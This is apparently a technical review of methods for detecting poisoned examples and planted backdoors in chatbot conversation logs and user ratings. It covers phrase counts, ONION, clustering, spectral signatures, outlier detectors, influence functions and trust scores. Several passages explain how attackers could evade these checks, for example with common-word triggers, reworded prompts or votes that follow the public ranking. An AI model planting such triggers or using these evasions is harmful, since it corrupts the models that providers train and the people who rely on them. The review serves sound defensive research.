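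### Counting users and looking at the responses

For example, three phrases might become more common in the same month. The first is the trigger from the earlier example, which the attacker sent from 20 accounts. The second comes from one person's script, and the third comes from a template that many people copied. A particular kind of response, such as one that recommends the bank, makes up 1% of the log overall.

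| Phrase | Conversations, last month to this month | z by conversations | Users, last month to this month | z by users | Conversations with the unusual response | z for the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 2 to 40 | 4.4 | 2 to 20 | 3.2 | 30 of 40 | 47 |
| One person's script | 2 to 400 | 8.4 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 4 of 400 | 0 |
| Popular template | 50 to 1,000 | 20.7 | 45 to 800 | 18.8 | 12 of 1,000 | 0.6 |

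Ranking by conversations puts the trigger last. Ranking by users moves it above the script, if the total number of users was the same in both months, but still leaves it far below the popular template. The trigger comes first only when the ranking uses the response.

Ranking phrases by the number of users who wrote them can miss an attacker who sends every poisoned conversation from one account, so a provider should also rank them by the number of conversations they appear in. The number of users is uncertain when the log identifies people only by IP address, as WildChat does.

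To score responses, the provider must choose which features to look for, such as company names, links, refusals or a change of language. It can also treat a thumbs up as a feature, which is useful against an attacker who controls only the ratings. Each feature adds more tests, which raises the Bonferroni threshold. With ten million phrases and 100 features, there are a billion combinations and the threshold is about 6.5, still far below the trigger's score of 47.

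### A phrase that predicts the output too well

The response scores in the table use a formula from He and colleagues. If n conversations contain a phrase, p̂ is the share of them with a given output and p is that output's share of the whole dataset, then:

z = (p̂ − p) / √[p(1 − p)/n]

When every conversation with the phrase has the output, the z-score is higher if that output is normally rare. Fifty such conversations give a score of 7 if half the log has the output, and 70 if 1% does.

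He and colleagues designed the test for classifiers, models that assign each text a label such as "positive" or "negative". They reasoned that a single word shouldn't determine the label, so an extreme association between a word and a label suggests either a flaw in the data or a planted trigger. They looked for words that scored at least 18 standard deviations from the average, and removed every training example that combined such a word with its associated label.

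The single-word test was tried on four datasets in which a fifth of the training data was poisoned. It caught every example in which the trigger was a set of rare words or an inserted sentence. When the trigger was an unusual sentence structure, it caught about 99% in three datasets but only 74% in the fourth, which consisted of news articles. It may have caught these because the rewritten sentences favoured certain words, such as "when" and "if". The false positive rate, which is the share of clean examples discarded, ranged from zero to 26.5%.

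Catching most of the poisoned examples did not always stop the attack. When He and colleagues added a grammar check to the test on news articles, they caught about 93% of the poisoned examples, but the rest were enough to teach the model the backdoor, which still worked 99.5% of the time.

At a lower poisoning level of 1%, the test caught 83% of the movie reviews poisoned through sentence structure and wrongly flagged 19% of clean reviews. On a set of questions and answers, it caught over 99% of the poisoned examples, with a similar false positive rate. But 1% was about 670 reviews or 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, far more than the 50 to 90 examples in Souly's experiment.

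Chat logs also lack the property the test depends on, because words in a prompt are supposed to determine the answer. "Translate into French" predicts a French response almost perfectly, and questions about mortgages predict the names of banks. A reviewer would have to separate these sensible associations from ones with no apparent reason, and the classification experiments don't show how many associations there would be to review. The review *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) notes that only a few studies have treated backdoors as misleading correlations.

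### Removing words that don't fit

An older method, *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020), looks for odd words in each text separately. It uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. A word's suspicion score is p₀ − pᵢ, where p₀ is the sentence's perplexity and pᵢ is its perplexity without word i. In "I really love cf this 3D movie", deleting "cf" makes the sentence much more predictable, so "cf" gets a high score and the filter removes it.

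Qi and colleagues built ONION mainly to clean prompts before they reach a model that may already contain a backdoor. In a test on movie reviews with rare-word triggers, it removed 76% of the trigger words, and 56% of the words it removed from poisoned sentences were triggers. Most of the non-trigger words it removed were also rare.

Qi and colleagues also tried ONION on training data. It lowered the success rate of a rare-word attack on BERT, a widely used language model, by 87 percentage points, but lowered the success rate of an inserted-sentence attack by only 3 points. They explain that ONION deletes words but keeps the example, so the remaining words of the inserted sentence still served as the trigger.

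ONION performed worse in later tests. He et al. found that attacks still succeeded about 99% of the time after ONION cleaned the training data, even when the triggers were rare words. The amount of poison may explain part of the gap. A fifth of the data was poisoned, so even a filter that missed only a quarter of the triggers would leave many for the model to learn from. According to *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024), ONION also does poorly against triggers based on sentence structure, because they don't show up as a change in perplexity.

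This method is hard to apply to chat logs because they are full of names, code and misspellings. Naous and colleagues measured how well models predict WildChat users' messages. Perplexity was 26 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, and 5.6 for a model they had trained on users' messages. A filter that used the second kind of model might raise fewer false alarms, but they built theirs to simulate users and did not test it as a filter.

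### Where phrase searches fail

Frequency monitors are poor at detecting extra uses of a common word. Suppose "think" normally occurs in 50,000 of a million conversations and an attacker adds 200 more that contain it. The log-odds z-score is only about 0.7, and reaching 5.7 would take roughly 1,700 extra conversations.

Common words can work as triggers. Fu and colleagues tried several triggers for making Llama-3-8B and Qwen-1.5-14B mention Tesla. "Think" raised the rate of mentions by 57 percentage points in Llama and 88 in Qwen, while "please" raised it by only 7 and 3. Phrases that didn't fit the surrounding text worked best: "SUDO" and "energy saving mode" each raised the rate by more than 93 points in both models. An attacker who wants a reliable backdoor therefore has some reason to choose an out-of-place phrase, which is the easiest kind to find, but the result for "think" means a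 provider can't count on attackers doing so.

Checking whether a word predicts a particular response helps here. He and colleagues found that their test cut the success rate of common-word triggers from nearly 100% to below 10%, though again with a fifth of the data poisoned. In the "think" example, if all 200 added conversations share a response that normally makes up 1% of the log, the response z-score is about 9, which passes the 6.5 threshold. But "mortgage" and hundreds of other words that legitimately predict the same response could rank above "think".

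Rewording defeats exact counts more directly. If an attacker spreads 200 prompts evenly across ten wordings, each wording appears only 20 times, too few for even the exact test to flag. MinHash may group some of the wordings, but not those with little text in common. Hillel's results suggest that an attacker could vary the wording with little downside.

Some poisoned data contains no telltale phrase. Draganov and colleagues used a model that favoured the United Kingdom to write short answers to ordinary requests, then deleted every example that matched any of about 100 patterns such as "British" or "Parliament". Other models trained on the remaining answers still developed a preference for the country. The word-frequency filter did not stop the attack. Ordinary chat users would struggle to copy it, however, because it requires control of the responses and because its success depended on the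 share of poisoned data, which was 100% in the main experiments.

Harmless templates fill the list of flagged phrases with false alarms, because their wording really is new and repetitive. Once reviewers have cleared a template, the monitor can stop reporting its fixed text. It should still count the words users put into the blanks and check whether the responses change, because otherwise an attacker could hide a trigger in an approved template.

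## Grouping conversations and scoring outliers

An attacker can reword a prompt, but every poisoned example still has to push the model towards the same behaviour. Some monitors therefore compare whole prompts or responses instead of counting phrases. Grouping methods search for tight groups, on the assumption that poisoned examples resemble one another more closely than clean ones do. Outlier methods rely on the opposite assumption, that poisoned examples differ from everything else in the log, so they score each example by its distance from the rest and flag the highest scores.

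An attack can fit one assumption and violate the other. If someone submits 100 near-identical conversations, each has 99 close neighbours. A score based on the distance to the nearest few neighbours would make them look more normal than a single sincere question about a rare topic, such as medieval Icelandic tax law. If the attacker makes the 100 conversations look like varied, ordinary requests, neither kind of method has much to detect.

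### Compact groups of responses

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, look for groups mainly among the responses. They assume direct submission, in which the trigger can take many forms but the response has to contain the text the model is meant to learn, and that text tends to repeat.

Their method starts by having a small reference model, which has not seen the suspect data, answer every prompt again. The program splits each submitted response into sentences and calculates the percentage of each sentence's two-word sequences that also occur in the reference answer. The lowest percentage becomes the response's score, so one planted sentence is enough to give a long and otherwise normal response a low score. Any response that scores below 10% is treated as suspicious.

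The program then uses TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) to turn each suspicious response into a list of word weights. In the basic form of TF-IDF, a word's weight is its count in the response multiplied by ln(N/d), where N is the number of responses and d is the number containing the word. In a set of 10,000 responses, a word found in half of them gets a weight of about 0.7 per use, and a word found in only 100 gets about 4.6. Two responses that share a rare planted sentence therefore end up close together.

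Next, k-means clustering divides the responses into k groups. It places k centres, assigns each response to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The program tries up to ten groups and stops where adding another barely reduces the distances between responses and their centres. Finally, it measures the average distance from each group's members to their centre, keeps the group with the largest average as clean, and discards the others as poisoned.

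The filter raises the share of poisoned conversations before clustering begins. In the translation tests, it wrongly flagged up to 15% of clean examples. If it wrongly flagged 15% of the clean conversations in the bank example and caught all 100 poisoned ones, about 1,600 of the 10,000 conversations would go on to clustering, and the poisoned share would rise from 1% to about 6%.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two Chinese–English translation datasets and on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. The triggers were rare strings such as "GF", pairs of interjections such as "well" and "oh", or an unusual sentence structure. Each poisoned response was a normal answer with a fixed sentence added, such as "But this is a wrong answer." The method caught 96% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples, with a false positive rate that rounded to zero. It reduced the rate at which a fine-tuned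 Llama-2-7B model produced the planted text on triggered prompts from 80%–99% to zero.

The stated poison rates for the main tests were 1% for rare strings, 2% for interjections and 5% for sentence structure. These rates seem to apply to each trigger, not the whole dataset. There were three rare strings and three pairs of interjections, each with its own planted sentence, and the reported scores for the translation data are consistent only if about 3% of the data was poisoned in the rare-string test and 6% in the interjection test.

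Chen and colleagues also ran each stage separately on 10,000 translation examples. At the lowest rate, 1%, the true and false positive rates were:

| Trigger | Filter only | Clustering only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare strings | 100% and 14.9% | 99.7% and 23.2% | 65.4% and 0% |
| Pairs of interjections | 100% and 14.7% | 67.8% and 23.5% | 98.7% and 0% |
| Sentence structure | 100% and 14.7% | 99.0% and 43.8% | 99.0% and 0% |

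The 65.4% is close to two thirds, as would happen if k-means put all the examples for one of the three rare strings in the clean group. That would leave about 100 examples of a single backdoor in the data, which was enough to plant a backdoor in Souly's experiments. Elsewhere in the paper, what looks like the same test gave 98%, so the result may depend on the random sample or on where k-means places its first centres.

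Even with no poison present, the method discarded 4.7% of one translation dataset, 0.04% of the other and 9.4% of CoQA, presumably because k-means continued to divide the suspicious responses and the program kept only the loosest group. A provider that checks its logs every month would probably be checking clean data most of the time, so these figures matter more to it than the zeros in the main results.

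A real chat log would be even harder to filter. Two good answers to an open question can share few word pairs, so the filter might flag most of the log. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing answers to open questions remains unsolved. WildChat's hundreds of templates would also produce many tight groups of harmless responses, and the method would discard them all. The method could still list groups for a reviewer, who would need other evidence to judge them, such as whether a group spans many new accounts.

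The filter may also miss attacks carried out by chatting with a hosted model. A reference model given one of Hillel's random-choice prompts would sometimes pick the false statement too, so the logged response would look normal.

The method needs only about 203 billion arithmetic operations per translation example on a graphics processor (GPU), compared with 1,103 billion for ONION and 51,894 billion for a method that rewrites each input and checks whether the output changes. At that rate, one data-centre GPU could filter a million examples in several hours, although chat conversations are often longer than translation examples. Memory is a tighter limit than computation. Clustering one of the full translation datasets without the filter needed more than the 256 GB on the team's machine.

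Larger reference models wrongly flagged fewer clean examples, but the improvement leveled off. A model with 2 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) wrongly flagged 30% of clean examples, one with 78 million flagged 15%, and one with 610 million flagged 14%. The filter worked equally well when the reference model contained a different backdoor.

### Looking inside a trained model

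The idea of separating poisoned examples from clean ones by clustering comes from work on classifiers. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a poisoned model can give two inputs the same label for different reasons. It might label a real speed-limit sign "speed limit" because of the sign's design, but give a stop sign the same label because of a sticker on it. This difference should appear in the activations, the numbers a network computes while producing its answer.

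Activation clustering begins by training a classifier on the suspect data. It then runs every training example through the classifier, records the activations of the last hidden layer, and groups them by label. It reduces each example's activations to ten numbers and uses k-means to split each label's examples into two clusters.

This method separated poisoned handwritten digits from clean ones with almost 100% accuracy, while clustering the raw images reached only 59%. In the only text experiment, the team added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. These poisoned reviews made up about a tenth of the reviews labelled negative, and the method found all of them with no false positives.

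K-means produces two groups even when the data is clean, so a further check is needed to tell whether either group is poisoned. One option is to compare their sizes. Clean labels split somewhere between 50/50 and 70/30, while poisoned labels usually split into a large clean group and a small poisoned one. Another is the silhouette score, which compares each example's distance to its own group with its distance to the other. Eight of the ten poisoned labels had higher silhouette scores than the clean labels.

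The most reliable check was to train a new classifier without one group and then use it to label that group. The group's score is the number of examples that get their original label divided by the number that get the most common other label. Clean groups scored at least 3.5 and poisoned groups at most 0.13, but the check requires another training run.

Later work on images found the silhouette score less dependable. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) used backdoors that arose in ordinary training without an attacker. Many clean image sets scored as high as sets containing images with a trigger, and some scored higher.

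### Spectral signatures and SPECTRE

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the same kind of internal record but replace clustering with a score. For each label, the program subtracts the average record from every example's record and finds the direction along which the results vary most, known as the top singular direction. Example i then gets the score:

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

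The score for example i is ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)², its squared distance from the average along v, where R(xᵢ) is the example's record, R̄ is the average record for its label, and v is the top singular direction. The program removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model. The number removed is 1.5 times the maximum number of poisoned examples expected.

This outlier score relies on the poisoned examples forming a group. A few hundred examples displaced in the same way can determine the top direction, whereas scattered outliers would pull it in many different ways.

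On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images for each of ten labels, the method usually removed all or all but a few of the 250 or 500 poisoned images added to one label. After retraining, the backdoor had almost no effect. The method failed when Tran and colleagues applied it to the raw images.

Removing the poison this way also removes clean data. If a provider expects up to 250 poisoned images but doesn't know which label they are in, it has to remove 375 images from each of the ten labels. At least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed images are clean, which is 7% of the clean data.

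Tran and colleagues also proved that the score separates nearly all the poison from the clean examples when the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on either group's variance in any direction and ε is the share of poison. This condition becomes much harder to meet as poison gets rarer. To meet it, the averages must be about 11σ apart with 5% poison, and about 82σ apart with 90 poisoned examples in 100,000. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also work at smaller distances. In image tests, the poison made up about 5% or 10% of one label. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that poisoning only 1% of the data was enough for attacks on models of computer code to succeed every time.

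SPECTRE, which Hayase, Kong, Somani and Oh introduced in 2021, is designed to strengthen the signature. Poisoned examples distort the average and spread that the program measures, and this distortion can hide them. SPECTRE estimates the spread of the clean data using robust statistics, which a minority of extreme examples cannot distort much. It then rescales the records so that clean data varies about equally in every direction and the poison stands out more.

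*Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE against an attack on condensed training sets, with uneven results. SPECTRE separated the poisoned examples in a set of house-number photographs but not in CIFAR-10, and its accuracy on a third image dataset never exceeded 50%.

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE normally examine one label at a time, but chat logs have no labels. A provider could group conversations by topic or treat the whole log as one class, but the direction of greatest variation might then separate English from Russian, or code from prose. Tran and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by merging cats and dogs into one class. Spectral signatures still removed nearly all the poison, but images of cats and dogs are far less varied than a month of conversations.

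### Outlier scores

An isolation forest, a general-purpose outlier detector that Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, needs no labels. It takes a small random sample of the data, often 256 examples, picks one measurement at random and splits the sample at a random value. It keeps splitting the parts until every example is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. Unusual examples tend to be alone after only a few splits. The program repeats this with many samples and gives each example the score:

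s = 2^(−h/c)

Here h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the example, and c is the number expected for a typical one, about 10.2 in a sample of 256. A typical example scores about 0.5, and one isolated after five splits scores about 0.71. For a chat log, the measurements would usually be the numbers in each conversation's embedding.

A tight group is hard to isolate because a random split rarely falls between near-identical examples. Small samples reduce this problem because they include few members of the group. If 1% of the log is poisoned, a sample of 256 contains two or three poisoned examples on average. If only 90 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, about a fifth of samples contain any. But sampling helps only if the poisoned examples look unusual, unlike an ordinary question about savings accounts.

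Other detectors are designed for text. Context Vector Data Description (CVDD) learns several patterns of normal text and scores each new text by its distance from them. DATE trains a model to identify which words a program has replaced and how, and treats texts as unusual when the model does badly on them. Simplified Isolation Kernel (SIK) converts embeddings into longer vectors that are mostly zeros, which should make outliers easier to find.

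*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) tested all three on data closer to a provider's fine-tuning set than images are. Its attack makes a fine-tuned model repeat questions that other people contributed. Each poisoned record pairs a request for a question on some topic with an ordinary maths question. In one model, the attack raised the share of other people's questions that could be recovered nearly word for word from 2.4% to 8.4%.

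The paper's best-known extraction figures come from only 50 poisoned examples, but the filtering test used 100, mixed with 5,040 clean ones. After removing duplicate texts, Furukawa and Oprea set each detector to flag the most unusual 2%. They reported F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R) and equals 1 for a perfect detector:

| Detector | Prompts only | Responses only | Prompts and responses |
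|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0 | 0.378 | 0.139 |
| DATE | 0.038 | 0 | 0 |
| SIK | 0 | 0.020 | 0 |

Five of the nine combinations caught no poison. The best, CVDD on responses, had a precision of 37% and a recall of 39%. SIK on responses scored about 2% on both, the same as flagging 2% of the data at random. A language model asked to judge each example's quality and safety also did badly, with an F1 of 0.024.

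CVDD did far better than chance, probably because the poisoned responses are questions in a dataset where most responses are solutions. It still missed most of the poison, even though its cut-off matched the true share of poisoned data, which a provider wouldn't know.

Removing duplicates probably made the attack look stealthier than it was. The attacker used five topics with 20 questions each, and DATE's 40% recall on prompts is consistent with catching two of only five distinct poisoned prompts in the test. Before deduplication, each of those prompts would have appeared about 20 times. A simple count of repeated prompts might have found the poisoned prompts that all the outlier detectors missed.

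An attacker could avoid exact repeats. In the hosted version of the attack, Furukawa and Oprea asked the chatbot for questions on each topic, using seven or eight different opening words. This produced a few dozen distinct prompts, although they still shared a template. The hosted attack was also weaker, raising the recovery rate from 2.4% to 3.5% in the same model. The filtering test covered only direct submission.

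### Measuring an example's influence

Poisoned examples that look ordinary may still have an unusual effect on the model. An influence function estimates this effect without retraining the model once for every example. In a simple form, the influence of training example z on test example q is:

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts an example. The gradient ∇L describes how the loss changes when each model parameter changes slightly, and H describes how the gradient changes. A positive score means training on z makes the model better at predicting q.

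H has a row and a column for every parameter, so its exact inverse is impossible to calculate for a large model. An approximation called EK-FAC makes this feasible for models with up to 52 billion parameters, according to *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Li, 2026).

Li looks for poison by reversing the meaning of the test examples, for instance by putting "Sorry, NOT" in front of a film review. This should reverse the influence of a clean training example that helped the model recognise praise, but a poisoned example should keep its influence because it taught the model to respond to the trigger whatever the rest of the review says.

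In a test on 1,000 film reviews, 3.3% of them poisoned, one reversal flagged all the poisoned reviews, but only 3.5% of the reviews it flagged were poisoned, which is barely better than chance. In a related experiment, Li also chose the 100 test examples with the most trigger words, which a provider couldn't do without knowing the trigger.

Li then combined six transformations, including paraphrases and added negations. Flagging the examples whose influence varied most across the six caught all the poison with 66% precision. Flagging only examples that looked suspicious under several kinds of transformation caught 91% of the poison with no false positives.

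These results need confirmation. The method that flags varying influence is hard to reconcile with the original idea that a poisoned example's influence stays the same. Li also reports an accuracy of 95.0% for the stricter method, but its precision and recall imply about 99.7%.

The results were weaker on school maths problems. Li poisoned 1% of the training examples so that the name "James Bond" would make the model answer "James Bond always wins." Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned, but only 15 of the top 100 were. Removing those 100 stopped the attack, even though most of the poisoned examples must have remained. Li attributes this to a few "critical" examples that do most of the damage. In the sentiment experiments, ranking examples by loss, with those the model predicted worst at the top, had found no poison in the first 1,000.

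The calculation takes a lot of time and memory. Scoring 1,000 examples under six transformations took up to four hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU, with T5-small, a model far smaller than any current chatbot. If the time grew in proportion, a million examples would take up to 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months. Li did not have enough memory to run the full method on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters. A simpler version caught all the poisoned examples, but only 5.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, compared with 5% of the whole dataset.

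### Checks that need a trained model

A provider can run Chen and Zhang's response clustering, an isolation forest, CVDD, DATE or SIK before fine-tuning. Some of these methods need their own model, but none needs a chatbot trained on the suspect log. Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and influence functions all need a model already trained on the suspect data, so they are not strictly pre-training checks.

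A provider could use these methods by fine-tuning a small trial model on the log, removing the examples they flag, and then training the real model on the rest. This only helps if the trial model learns the backdoor. In Tran's image tests, the weakest backdoor worked 74% of the time, and 57 of its 250 poisoned images went undetected, the most for any backdoor tested. The PoisonBench results showed that language models vary widely in what they pick up. If the trial model didn't learn the backdoor, these methods would have little to detect, and the real model might still learn it.

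## Scoring each user's record

An attacker who needs 50 or 200 poisoned examples may send several of them from one account. Each example may look only slightly odd, but a monitor that checks the account's whole record has more evidence.

Suppose a provider has a model that predicts whether people will like an answer. Honest users disagree with its predictions 20% of the time and hostile users 60% of the time. If 1% of users are hostile, a single disagreement raises the probability that a user is hostile to only about 3%. Seven disagreements in ten ratings raise it to about 73%, because a hostile user is 273 times as likely as an honest one to produce that record.

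This calculation treats a user's ratings as independent. An honest person who dislikes long answers might disagree with the model ten times for the same reason, so 73% overstates the evidence.

### Adding up unusual votes

Chatbot Arena, the site where people compare two anonymous models, has tried this on votes. The method in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) compares each new vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models and calculates a p-value, roughly the share of earlier votes at least as high as this one. It then combines a user's p-values with a formula that Ronald Fisher published in 1928:

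M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ)

If the user votes like everyone else, M follows a chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom. One vote with a p-value of 0.2 is unremarkable, but ten such votes combine to a p-value of about 0.04, and thirty to about 0.002. The site checks M at five random points in a user's first 100 votes so that users can't time their behaviour around the checks.

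*Chatbot Arena* tested the method on 25 anomalous users, who had typed repetitive or meaningless prompts such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 normal users with at least 50 votes each. At the stricter of two settings, the method flagged 14 users, 13 of them correctly. It missed the other 12 anomalous users, who had behaved abnormally only some of the time, so its true positive rate was 52%. The 90% that the paper reports as the true positive rate is roughly the precision.

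Half the users in this test were anomalous. If only 1% were, the same rates would give a precision of about 12%, though the false positive rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single mistake.

Other voting sites use similar checks. *SciArena* (2025) adopts the Chatbot Arena method for votes on answers about scientific literature. *3D Arena* (2025), which covers a site for comparing computer-generated 3D models, reports 31 flagged accounts out of 8,096. The threshold was strict enough that fewer than one honest account would be expected to be flagged by chance. Those 31 accounts almost certainly voted differently from the rest, but the test can't identify the reason.

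An informed attacker can avoid this kind of test. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated attackers who voted for one model whenever it appeared. Those who voted at random when it was absent were detected, but those who followed the public ranking instead easily avoided detection. A chatbot provider's predictions of what users will like aren't public, but an attacker can often guess which answers most people would prefer.

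### A trust score for each example

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, developed a score for users who label messages as safe or unsafe. The method first splits the data into several parts. For each part, it trains a classifier on the other parts and uses it to predict the labels that were held out. An example's own trust score is:

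f(x) = y × p + (1 − y) × (1 − p)

Here y is 1 if the user chose "unsafe" and 0 if the user chose "safe", and p is the classifier's probability that the message is unsafe. So f is simply the probability that the classifier gave to the user's choice. The final score also takes account of the user's other examples:

score(x) = α × f(x) + (1 − α) × g

Here g is the mean trust score of the user's other examples, and α sets how much the example's own score counts. The filter removes examples whose final score falls below a cut-off. The table shows the calculation for an invented user with five labels and α = 0.5.

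| Message | Probability of "unsafe" | User's label | Own trust score | Mean of the other four | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | Safe | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.70 | Safe | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.20 | Unsafe | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.40 | Unsafe | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.90 | Safe | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.24 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter removes all five examples, although it would have kept message 1 based on that message alone. A good record raises a low score. If another user's labels otherwise average 0.85, an example with a trust score of 0.30 ends up at about 0.58 and stays in the data.

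The published descriptions of α are slightly inconsistent. Ju and colleagues say that α = 0 makes the filter ignore the user's other examples, but in their formula α = 1 does this. Shuster and colleagues describe a version that adds α times the sum of the other trust scores, so α = 0 would ignore the other examples in that version. Anyone reusing the method should check which version their code follows.

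Ju and colleagues also tried two blunter filters. Per-user removal discards everything from a user who disagrees with the classifier too often. The combined filter does the same, then removes any remaining example whose label disagrees with the classifier.

### The SafetyMix tests

Ju and colleagues tested the filters on SafetyMix, a benchmark they built from messages that crowdworkers had written and labelled. They assigned 200 training messages to simulated users, about ten each. Half the users were honest, and the other half belonged to six hostile types. The researchers used each filter to clean the training data for a small safety classifier, then tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. The table gives the classifier's error rate.

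| Hostile half of the users | No filter | Per-example removal | Per-user removal | Combined filter | Soft score | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all honest) | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Flip most labels | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% | 15% | 8% |
| Flip most labels on hard messages | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% | 14% | 5% |
| Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 17% | 6% |
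| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% | 5% |
| Label mostly at random | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% | 9% | 6% |
| Submit only hard unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% | 30% | 5% |

The soft score is the weighted score from the worked example, and perfect removal uses the benchmark's record of which data is bad. Considering the user's record clearly helped against users who flipped labels. Per-user removal did worse than per-example removal against them because it also discarded the fifth of their messages that they had labelled correctly.

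The combined filter achieved its 12% by filtering very aggressively. It caught 83% of the bad examples with a precision of 54%, which implies that it discarded more than half of the training data. That can be worthwhile when half the users are hostile, but a provider with one hostile user in a thousand would lose a lot of honest data for very little benefit.

No filter beat plain training when hostile users submitted only hard unsafe messages marked safe. These messages contained no swear words or other obvious signs, and nobody else supplied similar ones with correct labels, so the checking classifier had no correct examples of them to learn from. Soft bootstrapping, which mixes each label with the model's own prediction during training, matched plain training's 21% error rate, and the other methods raised it. Per-user removal discarded 63% of the hostile examples and nothing else, yet the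 error rate rose to 38%.

The same weakness could affect a provider facing an attack like Hillel's. If only the attacker asks about an invented animal, every rating on that subject comes from the attacker. A checking model trained on one part of the log would learn the false claim and then assign a high probability to ratings that support it in another part. A model trained on an older, reviewed log would avoid this, but it would have no data about the animal and might give the false rating a probability near 0.5, which is not low enough to raise much suspicion.

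SafetyMix is now mainly of historical interest. Its classifier had 128 million parameters and learned a yes-or-no task from 200 examples, whereas a provider fine-tunes a far larger model to write text. The benchmark still shows that a filter can perform well against one kind of hostile user and badly against another.

### Tests on real chatbot users

Ju and colleagues also tried the soft score on 527 messages from 81 conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Three crowdworkers judged whether each message was a good response. Since the users had not labelled these messages, the team gave each message a trust score from an existing safety classifier. For several values of α, including the user's other messages gave better precision and recall than judging each message alone.

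This test covered bad messages, not false ratings or poisoning. Someone who is rude in one message is likely to be rude in the next, so a user's other messages were bound to help detect the bad ones. A patient attacker who writes politely would appear harmless.

A year later, Meta ran a larger test on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) trained a model on 94,428 ratings from BlenderBot's users to judge the chatbot's answers. The model's accuracy was 80.7% with all the ratings and 82.0% after per-user removal. Training instead on a smaller set of 22,928 labels from paid crowdworkers helped far more than filtering, giving 88.8%. Adding the filtered user ratings to those labels raised accuracy only to 89.2%, and lowered it on a separate safety test from 90.4% to 87.6%.

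A provider also shouldn't dismiss a user's ratings just because the user is abusive. Xu and colleagues classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. In those conversations, crowdworkers approved of 81% of the answers that users had liked and 77% of the answers that users had not rated. In standard conversations, the figures were 92% and 85%. Likes from abusive conversations were less informative, but many of them still seem to have been sincere.

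### Comparing several people's ratings of the same answer

A filter that checks users against a model trained on the crowd's labels will fail if most of the crowd is hostile. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) avoids this by having several people rate each message and analyzing who agrees with whom. It uses latent class analysis, a statistical method that doesn't require the text of the messages.

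The method assumes that every message belongs to one of two hidden groups, and that each user has some probability of labeling a message "safe" in each group. It starts with guesses for these probabilities and uses them to work out which group each message probably belongs to. It then uses those groupings to improve the probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. A user who nearly always gives the wrong label is very useful, because reversing the label usually gives the right answer.

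The ratings alone can't show which group is safe. Ilagan assumes the larger group is, since a decent chatbot should produce safe messages more than half the time. This assumption could fail in a small batch, or in one a provider selected because it looked suspicious, and the method would then reverse every label.

Ilagan simulated 50 users and 200 messages, with five ratings per message, so each user rated 20 messages on average. The method recovered the correct labels with high accuracy even when 90% of users were hostile and each flipped 95% of their labels. With that many flipped labels, only about 14% of all ratings would be correct, and a majority vote among five raters would be wrong about 98% of the time. When the hostile 90% mostly answered at random, the method did badly, sometimes worse than majority voting, because there was little agreement to learn from.

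The simulated users treat every message alike. Someone who rates honestly except on one subject, such as a particular bank, would look like an honest user who makes occasional mistakes. The method also needs at least twice as many messages as users, and it can't use anyone who only gives one kind of rating. In an ordinary chat log, only the person who received an answer rates it. Getting four more ratings would mean showing private conversations to other people or paying reviewers. Ilagan acknowledges the privacy problem but does not compare the method directly with Ju's filters.

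Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to preference tuning in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They estimate how reliably each annotator picks the better of two answers or recognises a tie. They use these estimates to choose the preferred answer, drop ties, and give more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. One dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators.

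In DPO training on MultiPref, the method raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on a test of difficult requests from 43.7% to 46.6%. With the weighting but without the reliability estimates, the win rate was 42.5%. For the stronger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the full method lowered the win rate slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. None of the annotators was known to be hostile, so these results concern honest disagreement and carelessness.

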